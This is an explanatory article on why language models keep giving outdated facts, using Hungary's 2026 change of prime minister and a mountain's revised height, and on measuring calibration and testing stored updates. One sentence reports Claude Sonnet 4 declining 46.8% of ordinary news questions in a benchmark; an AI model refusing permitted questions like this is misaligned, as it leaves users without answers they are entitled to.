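# Updating facts in language models: why old answers persist and what this does to the model's confidence

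## What it means to update a fact, and how a model's confidence is measured

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Any fact it can report without outside help is stored in its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers set by training. The training text ends at a date called the training cutoff, but facts keep changing after that. Ministers leave office, companies merge, and software libraries drop functions. Updating a fact means getting the model to give the answer that became correct after such a change, either by altering the weights or by supplying the fact when someone asks. This is harder than overwriting a database entry because the weights can hold both the old and new answers, with the model assigning some probability to each.

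For example, Hungary's prime minister changed on 9 May 2026, when Péter Magyar took the oath and ended Viktor Orbán's sixteen years in power (Muller, 2026, *Magyar sworn in as Hungary's prime minister*). Magyar still held the office in October (ABC News, 2026, *Hungary's Magyar vows accountability for Orbán era while holding firm on migration*). A model trained mostly on text from before May 2026, with no search tool, will probably answer "Viktor Orbán" when asked who the prime minister of Hungary is. Here, Orbán is the old answer and Magyar is the new answer.

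That reply is wrong, but the error differs from the better-known one of making something up. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the real date is in autumn. A model can't work out a birthday from other facts, so if its training data hardly mentions the date, its guesses vary. Kalai and Vempala (2023) had already shown, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, that a model which predicts text well will invent arbitrary facts of this kind at a rate close to the share of them that occur exactly once in its training data. Orbán's premiership, by contrast, appears in sixteen years of news reports that were correct at the time. Training a model to admit ignorance when it has little evidence will probably do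 little to correct its answer about Hungary, because it has plenty of evidence for the old one.

### What the training objective rewards

A language model is trained to predict text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to lower this penalty. The average penalty over the text is the cross-entropy loss, which does not measure whether a sentence is true or still up to date.

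Take 1,000 training passages that contain the words "the prime minister of Hungary is". In 900 of them the next word is Orbán and in 100 it is Magyar, and nothing earlier in the passages tells the two groups apart. If the model gives probability q to Orbán and the rest to Magyar, its average loss is

$$L(q) = -0.9 \ln q - 0.1 \ln (1-q).$$

The derivative, −0.9/q + 0.1/(1−q), is zero at q = 0.9, where the loss has its minimum of 0.325. A model that gave Orbán 0.99 would have a loss of 0.470, because it would give the correct name a probability of only 0.01 in the hundred Magyar passages. A model that gave Magyar 0.99, which is what a user in late 2026 would want, would have a loss of 4.15. The loss is therefore lowest when the model matches the frequencies, 0.9 and 0.1, and a model that hedges between the two names in this way has learned its text as well as possible. Kalai and colleagues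 state the general result that the optimal base model (the model after this first stage of training) has the same distribution as the training text, although reaching it exactly would take a prohibitive amount of data.

The optimum of 0.9 for Orbán holds only if nothing distinguishes the Magyar passages from the Orbán passages. Suppose 80 of the 100 Magyar passages open with a date in late 2026 and none of the Orbán passages do. The best prediction after such a date is Magyar, with probability 1. For a prompt without a date, only 20 Magyar passages remain against 900 Orbán passages, so the optimum for Orbán rises from 0.9 to about 0.98. Dates in new text can therefore help a model learn the new answer for dated prompts while making the old answer more likely for undated ones.

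Real models do not sit exactly at this optimum. They cannot keep a separate table of frequencies for every possible prompt, so they have to generalise, and generalising can favour one of two equally frequent answers. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) uses training sets in which every problem occurs twice, once with the correct answer and once with a corrupted one. A model that only matched frequencies would prefer the correct answer half the time, but models trained on this contradictory data tend to prefer the correct one. The proposed explanation is that training favours whatever shortens the description of the data, which correct answers do because they follow from the problem, unlike random errors. A coherent system of false answers would also shorten the description, so training would not filter it out. Superseded news looks coherent in this way. Old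 articles about Hungary agree about who chaired the cabinet and who went to the summits, so this mechanism gives little reason to expect the old answer to fade by itself.

Developers also train the base model to act as an assistant. Kalai and colleagues note that most tests used to compare assistants give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing scores better than admitting uncertainty. An assistant can therefore state a name without hedging even when the model assigns it a probability well below 1. The wording of the prompt also changes the probabilities, sometimes for no good reason.

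### Two heights for one mountain

Older OpenAI models show such a split for the height of Mount Bartle Frere, the highest mountain in Queensland, Australia. Many sources gave the height as 1,622 metres until a GPS survey recorded in 2016 found 1,611, and some government websites continued to show the earlier figure for years. The blog post *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground*, from around the turn of 2025, reports what the models predicted after the words "The height of Mount Bartle Frere, in metres, is". Once gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had produced "1,", the token "611" had a probability of 75.29%, "622" had 23.68%, and the third candidate, "613", had 0.13%. In GPT-4o the split was 99.3% to 0.7%, and 500 repeated requests returned the corrected height 494 times and the earlier one 6 times.

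Outsiders cannot count how often each figure occurs in OpenAI's training text, so they cannot use these numbers to test the frequency-matching optimum. The numbers do show that both answers were in the weights and that one was much stronger.

Irrelevant text in the prompt can displace an answer that a model gives with 99% probability. When the post put a sentence before the question saying that the writer had $1,622 in the bank, GPT-4o's probability for "622" rose from 0.7% to 67.9%. The writer argues that the sum had this effect only because 1,622 was already a plausible answer for the model, and that a balance of $100,000 would not make it give a mountain's height as 100,000 metres. That seems right, though the post reports no run with the larger sum. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) found a wider pattern in which sentences in the prompt change the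 probability of the answer even when they are counterfactual, and these changes affect whether the freely written answer is correct. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was not swayed by the bank balance and identified 1,622 as the older figure, but it then used 1,622 in a table of the highest points of the Australian states.

Those models are no longer in use, but both heights may persist in newer ones. *LLMpedia* (2026) describes an encyclopedia that language models write from memory, without retrieving documents. Its article *Bartle Frere*, by GPT-5-mini, gives 1,611 metres, while its article *Mount Bartle Frere* gives 1,622. The second article isn't attributed to a model, but GPT-5-mini probably wrote it too, since it wrote about a million of the collection's articles and two other models wrote 120,000 each.

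A measurement error and a superseded fact need different corrections. The mountain's old figure of 1,622 metres was a measurement error and was already false in 2010, so a correction should remove it for every date, except when the question is what maps used to show. "Orbán is prime minister of Hungary" was true until 9 May 2026, so the correction has to give it an end date and leave the history in place.

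### What a correct update has to do

At a minimum, an updated model must give the new answer to a present-tense question, so "Who is prime minister of Hungary?" gets Péter Magyar. It must also keep the old answer to a dated question, so "Who was prime minister of Hungary in 2020?" still gets Orbán. A test made up only of present-tense questions will not detect an update that wrongly makes Magyar the answer for 2020 as well.

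The update should also change the model's answers to questions that depend on the fact. If asked how many of the 199 seats in parliament the prime minister's party holds, an updated model should answer 141, the number Muller gives for Magyar's party, Tisza. If asked to suggest sitting heads of government for a panel, it should leave Orbán out. *BLINDTOCHANGE* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) defines an update as a pair, the old fact and the new fact, and a probe as any question whose set of valid answers differs before and after the update. A direct probe asks about the fact itself, such as "Is Anne Hidalgo currently serving as mayor of Paris?" An indirect probe depends on the fact without mentioning it. One example in the paper asks which leaders of major European capitals should sign a pledge on behalf of their cities. Hidalgo was an obvious suggestion until she left office on 28 March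 2026.

Phukan and colleagues tested models with web search, so their results concern looking things up rather than what the weights store. Still, on questions about officials who had left their posts, accuracy was a median of 15 points lower when the questions were indirect than when they were direct. Each model was using its own search tool at high reasoning effort. A correct answer to a direct question is therefore weak evidence that the model will also apply the change when asked indirectly.

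Finally, the update must leave unrelated facts alone. The capital of Hungary is still Budapest, and the person who took the EU flag off the parliament building in 2014 is still Orbán. These questions and the dated ones fall outside what *BLINDTOCHANGE* calls the set of probes, because their valid answers are the same before and after the update, so any change in how the model answers them counts as damage.

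Some facts change at about the same time as the updated fact but don't follow from it. *Péter Magyar is the Prime Minister of Hungary* (Hungary's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) records that Anita Orbán became foreign minister on 12 May. Her appointment can't be inferred from Magyar's election, so it needs a separate update. A scoring script that treats every appearance of "Orbán" as a sign of the old answer will mark a correct reply about the new cabinet as wrong.

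### Where to read a model's confidence

A model may give the new answer with a probability of 0.55 or 0.99, and as the mountain example showed, even a probability of 0.99 can drop when the prompt changes slightly. Judging an update therefore requires measuring the model's confidence as well as checking its answers.

One place to read it is the token probabilities. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, compute the probability of an answer Y to a question X by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it:

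$$P(Y \mid X) = \prod_{i} P(y_i \mid X, y_{<i}).$$

The answer probability is the probability a model gives to an answer as the continuation of a sentence. To compare candidate answers, divide each one's probability by the total for all the candidates. If "Viktor Orbán" has 0.72 and "Péter Magyar" has 0.08, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other ways of continuing the sentence, the normalised values are 0.9 and 0.1. Wording can distort the result badly. In one example, replacing the correct answer "devoted" with "dedicated" raised its probability from 0.04 to 0.94. One way to deal with this is to add up the probabilities of several phrasings of the same answer.

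The method needs token probabilities, which companies do not always provide. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* explains how to request their logarithms through the company's API. But according to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, OpenAI no longer returns them for its GPT-5 models, Anthropic has never offered them, and Google returns them only for the twenty most likely tokens at each position.

Confidence can be measured in any model by asking the same question many times and counting how often the replies agree. In the post about the mountain, 494 of 500 replies agreed, or 98.8%, which is close to the token probability of 99.3%. Semantic entropy refines this method by grouping replies with the same meaning before counting. The sampling temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, has to be high enough. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token,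 so a split of 75 to 24 would look like unanimity.

The remaining way to measure confidence is to ask the model how sure it is, as a percentage. The model generates this number as text, shaped by the same assistant training as its answer, and the number need not agree with the token probabilities or the count of samples.

### Scoring the confidence

However a model's confidence is measured, researchers usually ask whether the model is calibrated. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) explains calibration using the example of a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 30% of the days for which the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, about 70% of the answers a model gives with a confidence of 0.7 should be correct. Jiang and colleagues tested three models of their day, T5, BART and GPT-2, and found them poorly calibrated, with confidence often close to 0 or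 1.

The common summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of the answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where B_m is the m-th of M groups and n the number of answers. Here is an invented example with 100 answers.

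| Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 30 | 0.70 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.020 |

The ECE is 0.095. The model is overconfident in the top row and underconfident in the bottom row, and the two errors do not cancel because the formula takes absolute values.

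A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to trust. The model in the table gets 71 of 100 answers right, so if it gave every answer a confidence of 0.71, its ECE would be zero, but users couldn't use that confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures how well confidence separates the two. The curve plots the share of right answers that meet a confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers that meet it, as the threshold falls. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for no separation. If all the answers in each row of the table share that row's confidence, the model's AUC is 0.64.

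The Brier score measures both properties at once. It is the average of (c − o)², where c is the confidence and o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The model in the table and the model that always gives 0.71 both score 0.206, because overconfidence raises the first model's score about as much as failing to separate right answers from wrong ones raises the second's. The Brier score also reflects partial updates. A model that wrongly answers "Orbán" at 0.9 scores 0.81 on that question. If further training lowers the confidence to 0.55, the answer is still wrong, but the score drops to 0.30.

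These measures can look good even when a model gets every changed fact wrong, if few of the facts in the test have changed. Kalai and colleagues argue that miscalibration is small after the first stage of training, but they mean calibration relative to the training text, which their theory assumes contains no errors. A 2019 article about Orbán's government was accurate when it was written, but it can become outdated. For example, a model might answer 1,000 questions, all with a confidence of 0.9, and get 882 of the 980 unchanged facts right but all 20 changed facts wrong. All the answers fall into one group with an accuracy of 0.882, so the ECE is only 0.018. On the 20 changed facts alone, the ECE is 0.9, and the AUC is undefined because there are no right answers to rank against the wrong ones.

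## Why the old answer keeps winning

A model whose training text ends before 9 May 2026 answers "Orbán" because no successor appears in that text. It is harder to explain why a model still gives the old answer to a plain question when its training text runs well past that date and includes reports about Magyar's government. Researchers have proposed several causes: the old answer appears in more text, new web crawls contain old pages, most sentences carry no date, superseded facts are more consistent than random errors, and neural networks are slow to absorb new facts. The evidence for these causes is uneven.

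Models also make up answers, in addition to repeating old ones. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) separates stale recall, where the model names a former office-holder, from confabulation, where it invents an answer. Confabulations outnumbered stale recalls in all six small models it covers, including Llama-2-7B-Chat (864 to 190) and Gemma-2-9B (135 to 71).

### Sixteen years of text against five months

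Suppose that websites mention Hungary's prime minister equally often every month, and that a model's training cutoff falls in early October 2026. Orbán's sixteen years in office supply 192 months of text, and Magyar's term supplies five. Orbán has 97.5% of the mentions, so a model that matches those frequencies gives him a probability of about 0.975. Real coverage is less even. A change of government brings a burst of articles, which helps the new answer, but other sites have had years to copy and cite the older ones.

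In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) measured how much more often older material appears in training text. They used medical reviews from the Cochrane Collaboration, which pools the research on a question and updates many of its reviews as new trials come in. The training text of OLMo 2, one of the models they tested, is public, so they searched it for the title of every review. The average number of hits was highest for the earliest reviews and fell almost steadily for later ones.

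It is less clear that these counts make models give outdated answers. For 512 questions, a later review had changed the verdict between "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". The eight models gave the outdated verdict on 32.0% to 40.6% of them, but guessing at random among the three verdicts would do so a third of the time, and always answering "not enough information" would do so 46% of the time. OLMo 2, the model with the searchable text, had the lowest rate. Vladika and colleagues found better evidence in the models' explanations, where outdated references were the most common reason for a wrong verdict. They present the link between frequency and outdated answers as a hypothesis.

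Other researchers have studied how the effect of frequency changes during training by testing checkpoints, copies of a model saved along the way. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that OLMo recalls facts more reliably the more often they occur in its training text, and that this link appears early and grows stronger. But *LMEnt* (2025), which compared the facts a model learned and forgot in each stretch of 20,000 training steps, concluded that frequency alone does not determine learning or forgetting. The model learned the highest percentage of facts in the last stretch, so when a fact appears in training may also matter.

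Frequency can also help the new answer. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) examines models during further training on updated documents. How often an entity occurred in the original training text was the strongest predictor of whether the model learned the update, and models barely learned updates about rarely mentioned entities. A new prime minister of Hungary should therefore be easier to teach than a new mayor of a small town, even though the old prime minister appears in far more of the original training text than the old mayor.

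None of these studies counts how often the old and new answers to the same question appear in the training data and then checks which one the model gives. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026), which elicits newer facts that models store but do not give by default, reports results consistent with a role for recent data, but four models are too few to separate that role from the effect of model capacity. Frequency is a well-supported explanation of which facts a model can recall, but still a hypothesis about which of two stored answers it will give. Where the training text is open, researchers could test this hypothesis directly by counting the Orbán and Magyar passages up to each checkpoint and comparing their ratio with the model's answer probabilities.

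### Old pages in new crawls

A developer can collect text up to March 2023 and still train a model mostly on older versions of the same pages. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced a way to detect this without access to the training text. They downloaded monthly versions of the 5,000 most edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it is low for text that the model predicts well. After discarding the highest and lowest 2.5% of values, they averaged the rest for each month. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

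The method recovered a known date for several models trained on the Pile, an open collection that includes three copies of Wikipedia as it stood in March 2020. Their perplexity dropped noticeably on versions from around that month. RedPajama's training text included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but its perplexity was lowest on versions from the middle of 2019, almost four years earlier.

To find out why, Cheng and colleagues indexed nearly four trillion tokens of open training text and searched it for passages resembling the Wikipedia articles. They dated each match by finding the monthly version of the article that differed from it by the fewest character edits. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training text came from versions older than 2023. Many were in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that most of these models depend on. A crawl from 2023 contains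 versions of Wikipedia articles going back to 2016, partly because other sites copy them. FalconRW's training data excluded wikipedia.org, but the model's perplexity was still lowest on article versions from around January 2020.

Deduplication, the step that removes repeated text, should limit such copies, but it often missed them, including some that differed only in spaces or citation numbers. It can also make a model's knowledge more outdated. One version of the Pythia models was trained on the Pile and another on a deduplicated Pile. Deduplication removed the extra copies of the 2020 Wikipedia that the Pile's makers had deliberately added. This gave the older copies from web crawls more weight and made the effective cutoff earlier. Comparing the two versions provides the study's best evidence of cause and effect, because they differ in their training data.

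Perplexity on an article doesn't directly measure how a model answers questions, since two versions of a page can differ in wording and agree on every fact. In *Set the Clock* (2024), Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues tested answers using 20,148 questions drawn from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. They scored models against the answers for each year. Llama 2 has a cutoff of September 2022 but scored best against the answers for 2019. They suspected that recent years take up less of the training text, but left testing this to later work. The two studies' results are consistent, though neither study traces a particular wrong answer back to a surplus of old pages. Nobody outside the company can attempt this for a closed model, as Marone acknowledges in Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025).

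In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) extended the search for effective cutoffs to newer models, including closed ones. Perplexity tests need token probabilities, so they instead asked the models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. Another model scored each reply from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct answer. An algorithm then looked for dates when the average score changed abruptly.

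| Model | Declared cutoff | Detected drops | Average score before, between and after the drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 1.25, 0.93, 0.05 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | 1.11, 0.88, 0.13 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | mid-2024 | September 2023 | 0.72, 0.19 |

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that a model with two drops first learned from text up to the earlier date and then received more limited updates. That may be right, but the first drop falls within the same two weeks of February 2023 for five models from four developers: Claude Sonnet 4, Gemma 3 27B, Kimi K2 and two versions of Mistral Medium. Four companies probably did not end their main data collection so close together. A shared source of data, or a change in the difficulty of the questions, would explain the timing more easily.

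The benchmark also measures only whether a model answers correctly, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that old answers persist. For example, "Who was fatally shot outside a New York City hotel on 4 December 2024?" has no earlier answer to compete with the right one. A low score can also come from refusals, and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 46.8% of the questions about the period between its two drops. The results show that a declared cutoff can overstate how much a model knows about the last year or two before it, but not which answer the model gives about an office that changed hands in that time.

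### Text that doesn't say when

Few sentences about "the prime minister of Hungary" mention the year, and training usually ignores the date of the document. A sentence that puts LeBron James on the Cavaliers and one that puts him on the Lakers therefore look like conflicting claims, and the model may end up with low confidence in both. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) calls this averaging and proposes training the model to predict text from both its context and its date, so that the two sentences apply to different years and no longer conflict.

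Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, give a formula for how much a date can help. Let V be the value of a fact, Y the year and I the identity of the fact, such as a certain person's employer. Then

$$\min L_{\text{without year}} - \min L_{\text{with year}} = \mathrm{MI}(V; Y \mid I),$$

where L is the average loss and the right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, a measure of how much the year reveals about the value once the identity is known. In the earlier example of 900 Orbán passages and 100 Magyar passages, the lowest possible loss without dates was 0.325. If every passage carried a date that settled the name, the loss could fall to zero, so the dates would be worth 0.325 per passage.

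Missing dates in the training text explain why the old and new answers compete, and the amount of text supporting each would explain which one wins. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) reports that a model can pick up some sense of the present from verb tenses, and that word counts over OLMo 2's training text imply much the same current year as the model does.

The best evidence that time is part of the problem comes from a fine-tuning experiment in *Set the Clock*. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on questions paired with their 2022 answers, with no date in the prompt, using only questions for which it could already produce the 2022 answer when told the year. On a separate set of questions, drawn from other Wikipedia pages, its score against the 2022 answers rose by up to 62%. The fine-tuning had not directly supplied those answers, so Llama 2 must have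 already stored many of them but defaulted to answers from an earlier year. Some of the gain may come from practice with the answer format, although the untuned model had five worked examples to follow.

### One consistent alternative

The surplus of old text would matter less if training favoured true statements over false ones. *Truth as a Compression Artifact* is relevant here because it uses training sets that solve each problem once correctly and once wrongly. The current version keeps compression as a motivation for the experiments but withdraws the first version's claim to have measured it at work. The two experiments designed to isolate the mechanism turned out to measure something else.

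The experiments use 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. In one training set the wrong solution contains a random error. In another it follows a single false rule, which the author applied to every problem of the same type. The usual way to see which solution a model prefers is to compare the probability of the correct one with that of one wrong one. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* shows why this comparison misleads. Suppose the error can take N forms and the model simply reproduces the frequencies. The correct answer gets 0.5 and each wrong form gets 0.5/N. With twelve forms, about the average in these experiments, each wrong form gets 0.042, so the correct answer wins every comparison even though the wrong answers have just as much probability between them. The fairer measure adds up all the wrong forms:

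$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}.$$

A model that only matches frequencies scores 50% on this measure, whatever N is. Against random errors, the largest model in the main experiments, with 86 million parameters, scored 59.0%. In the one-to-one comparison, the correct answer had come out ahead in 87.4% of pairs. Smaller models showed no preference for the truth in this training set. Against the single false rule, no model of any size preferred the truth. Scores ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%, and about half of the shortfall from 50% disappeared when the solutions had equal length.

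Further runs varied the share of solutions that followed the false rule. When that share was 60%, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90%. Comparing each correct solution with a single false one is fair here because the false rule gives only one wrong answer per problem. These runs are the closest thing to a controlled test of the frequency explanation, since the proportions were set in advance. However, they involve mathematics and small models, and the paper makes no claims about commercial ones.

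The paper does not discuss outdated facts, so it is an inference that they behave like the false rule rather than like random errors. Random errors are spread over many answers, while outdated passages repeat the same one. If 400 of 1,000 undated passages name the right person and the other 600 each name someone different, a model that matches these frequencies gives the right name a probability of 0.4 and each wrong name 0.001. If the other 600 all give the old answer, Orbán, the model gives him 0.6 and the right person 0.4.

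The old answer can remain the most likely reply when the new answer's probability is split between spellings. If a model gives "Péter Magyar" a probability of 0.3, "Peter Magyar" 0.2 and "Viktor Orbán" 0.4, its most likely single reply is Orbán, although Magyar has a higher total of 0.5.

The old answer may have a further advantage if models learn to favor some kinds of text. *Formality is Favored* (2024) reports that models trained on conflicting information prefer certain sources, such as newspapers and scientific reports. The proposed explanation is that such text agrees more often with the rest of the training data. The first articles about a new government disagree with most earlier text on the subject, so on this account they would start at a disadvantage, though many appear in newspapers, which should help.

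### How new facts enter the weights

Even with balanced text, a network needs time to absorb a new fact. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on invented biographies, each giving a person's birthplace, employer and four other attributes. In the first of three phases, the models learned how common each value was overall, such as the share of people who work for a certain company. Their performance then plateaued for a time that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. In the third phase, they learned which value belonged to whom. During the plateau, the models formed the attention patterns that carry information from a person's name to the place where the model predicts the attribute. Without those patterns, the training signal reaches the wrong parts of the text.

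As soon as a model began to learn about the people in its training text, it also began to make confident, wrong predictions about people it had never seen, though with less confidence than for familiar ones. A model that later trains on new people has to unlearn these guesses first. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a model on new people, its accuracy on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the fine-tuning text reduced the damage but did not prevent the initial drop. The attention patterns stayed stable throughout, and a toy network without attention layers showed the same behaviour, so the damage probably occurs in the feed-forward layers, where models store much of their factual knowledge.

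The model lost its old knowledge first in these fine-tuning runs, probably because they contained only new people. A web crawl from late 2026, by contrast, still contains thousands of pages that call Orbán prime minister, and each of them reinforces the old answer. The experiment also added people rather than changing facts about known ones, so it is better evidence that models learn new facts slowly than that old answers are hard to replace.

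Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, tested facts that conflict with existing knowledge. They inserted false statements into the fine-tuning text of PaLM-8B, a Google model, and tracked how long the model remembered them afterwards. After 100 insertions each, it still remembered simple false facts thousands of steps later. The main experiment compared five outlandish paragraphs, each phrased in 200 ways, with sensible paragraphs built around the same keywords and with jumbled versions of the outlandish ones. After only ten presentations, the model still recalled some keywords from the outlandish paragraphs 10,000 steps later, but it forgot the sensible and jumbled versions much faster.

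A new fact can therefore take hold even when it conflicts with stored knowledge, and the conflict may help. How far this applies to Hungary is uncertain. "Péter Magyar is prime minister" contradicts what the model has stored, as the outlandish paragraphs did, but it is also an ordinary sentence about a politician, and the model forgot ordinary text quickly. Sun and colleagues used only five paragraphs, and they tested whether the model could fill in keywords within the inserted text, which is easier than answering a plain question when a well-established old answer competes with the new one.

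The order of the training text also affects how hard an old answer is to replace. Zhao and Zhu trained models on the same invented biographies, covering 2000 to 2024, in either chronological or shuffled order. The chronological models were accurate on the latest period but forgot earlier ones. The shuffled models did well on every period when the records included dates, but their facts were harder to change. At 110 million parameters and without dates, overwriting a fact took 88 training steps in the shuffled model and 51 in the chronological one. Across model sizes and types of update, chronological order reduced the number of steps by 27% to 58%.

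One explanation is that the number of training steps needed to replace an old answer is roughly the initial gap between the log-probabilities of the old and new answers, divided by the speed at which training closes it. That speed depends on the size of the first gradient. In the pair of 110-million-parameter models, the one trained on text in chronological order started with a gap 1.27 times as large as the shuffled model's, but its first gradient was 2.82 times as large, so it needed fewer steps. Developers normally shuffle web text, so their models are closer to the shuffled one, which was harder to update. Shuffling also removes a possible clue to dates. *Fresh in memory* (2025) found that a model's internal activations reflect how recently it trained on something, but when the text is shuffled, this has little to do with when the events took place.

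Zhao and Zhu count an update as complete once the new answer's probability passes the old one's, so a model can meet this criterion with the new answer at 0.41 and the old one at 0.40. They found the same advantage for chronological order under stricter criteria.

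## Testing whether the new fact is missing or only outweighed

Suppose a model's training text runs to October 2026, but the model still names Orbán when asked who Hungary's prime minister is. Either training left no usable trace of Péter Magyar's new office, or the weights contain it but the old answer outweighs it. The reply looks the same in both cases, but the repairs differ. A missing fact has to come from the prompt or further training, while a date in the question may be enough to bring out a stored one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* offers a test that tells the two cases apart for a single fact, and calls the second case parametric temporal conflict.

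### Scoring both answers twice

The test measures how probable the model finds each answer after a plain question and again after a dated one. The score of an answer *a* with *n* tokens, after a prompt *x*, is the average log-probability of its tokens:

$$s(a \mid x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(a_i \mid x, a_{<i}).$$

Scores are negative, and a score closer to zero means a more probable answer. Averaging keeps a long name from scoring lower merely because it has more tokens. The steps for Hungary are as follows.

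1. Give the model the plain question, "Who is the prime minister of Hungary?", and score both "Viktor Orbán" and "Péter Magyar" as answers.
2. Add a date that falls within the new holder's term, "As of October 2026, who was the prime minister of Hungary?", and score both names again.
3. Check whether the new answer's score after the dated question is at least −3. If it is lower, class the new answer as absent.
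4. If it passes, compare the two names. The model is updated if Magyar leads after both questions. The new answer is outweighed if Orbán leads after the plain question and Magyar leads after the dated one.

In symbols, with *q* for the plain question and *c* for the added date, the definition of a conflict has two parts:

$$P(a_{\text{old}} \mid q) > P(a_{\text{new}} \mid q), \qquad P(a_{\text{new}} \mid q, c) \gg P(a_{\text{old}} \mid q, c).$$

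The second part asks for a large lead, but when the paper counts conflicts, any lead is enough.

The scores below are invented to show how the test sorts four imaginary models.

| Model | Orbán, plain | Magyar, plain | Orbán, dated | Magyar, dated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.4 | −4.6 | −0.5 | −4.2 | Absent |
| B | −0.5 | −1.8 | −1.6 | −0.7 | Outweighed |
| C | −1.9 | −0.6 | −2.4 | −0.4 | Updated |
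| D | −0.4 | −2.7 | −0.6 | −2.2 | Passes the threshold, but Orbán leads both times |

Model B's last score could come from a three-token name with log-probabilities of −1.2, −0.5 and −0.4, which average −0.7. Model D fits none of the three classes. It gives Magyar enough probability to pass the threshold, but adding the date to the prompt doesn't raise him above the old answer, so the paper's method would keep the record without counting it as a conflict. A tester should report such cases separately, because a dated prompt won't fix them.

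The threshold is lenient. A score of −3 corresponds to an average probability of about 5% per token, so a three-token name that only just passes has a total probability of about 0.00012, or one in 8,000. A name can also pass because its later tokens are easy to predict once the first is in place. Magyar's surname may also score well because it is the Hungarian word for "Hungarian" and appears in many kinds of text about the country. Scoring the name of another Hungarian politician who never held the office would show how much probability a name gets from familiarity alone.

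A model might also pass by guessing well. Reports from before the election named Magyar as Orbán's main challenger, so a model with a cutoff in March 2026 could give him a high score for October without having read that he won. The tester should check the cutoff, and could add a question that nobody could have answered in advance, such as the date he took the oath. Failing the test is weaker evidence than passing it, because the model might still give the new answer if the question were worded differently.

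The right answer to the plain question also depends on what year the model assumes it is. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* reports that instruction-tuned models assume a current year within one year of the cutoff of their post-training data. If a model assumes the year is 2025, "Orbán" is the right answer for that year. A result of "outweighed" could therefore come from a wrong assumption about the date or from a surplus of old text.

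### Results for 8,746 changes of office

*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* applies the test to 8,746 changes of office from Wikidata, a public database. They cover heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. Each change took place between 2010 and 2024, the earlier holder had served at least 180 days, and the recorded end of one term and start of the next were at most 60 days apart. Automatic rules checked the dates and names. The paper releases 200 records for manual checking, but that work was not finished, so the data's error rate is unknown.

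The four models are base models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The paper leaves out versions trained as assistants because that training could obscure what the weights contain.

| Model | Old answer leads after the plain question | The date reverses the lead | New answer passes the threshold | Conflicts among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 53.0% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 4.1% |
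| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.4% | 3.6% | 39.8% | 7.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.0% | 6.0% | 64.6% | 8.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0% | 7.3% | 66.1% | 10.3% |

The last column gives the paper's headline rate, which depends on the threshold. Llama's rate, for example, is 13.9% at a threshold of −2 and 8.7% at −4. The order of the models hardly changes with the threshold. The rate rises from the smallest model to the largest, but only the comparison between the two Qwen models isolates the effect of size, because the other models also differ in training data and cutoff date.

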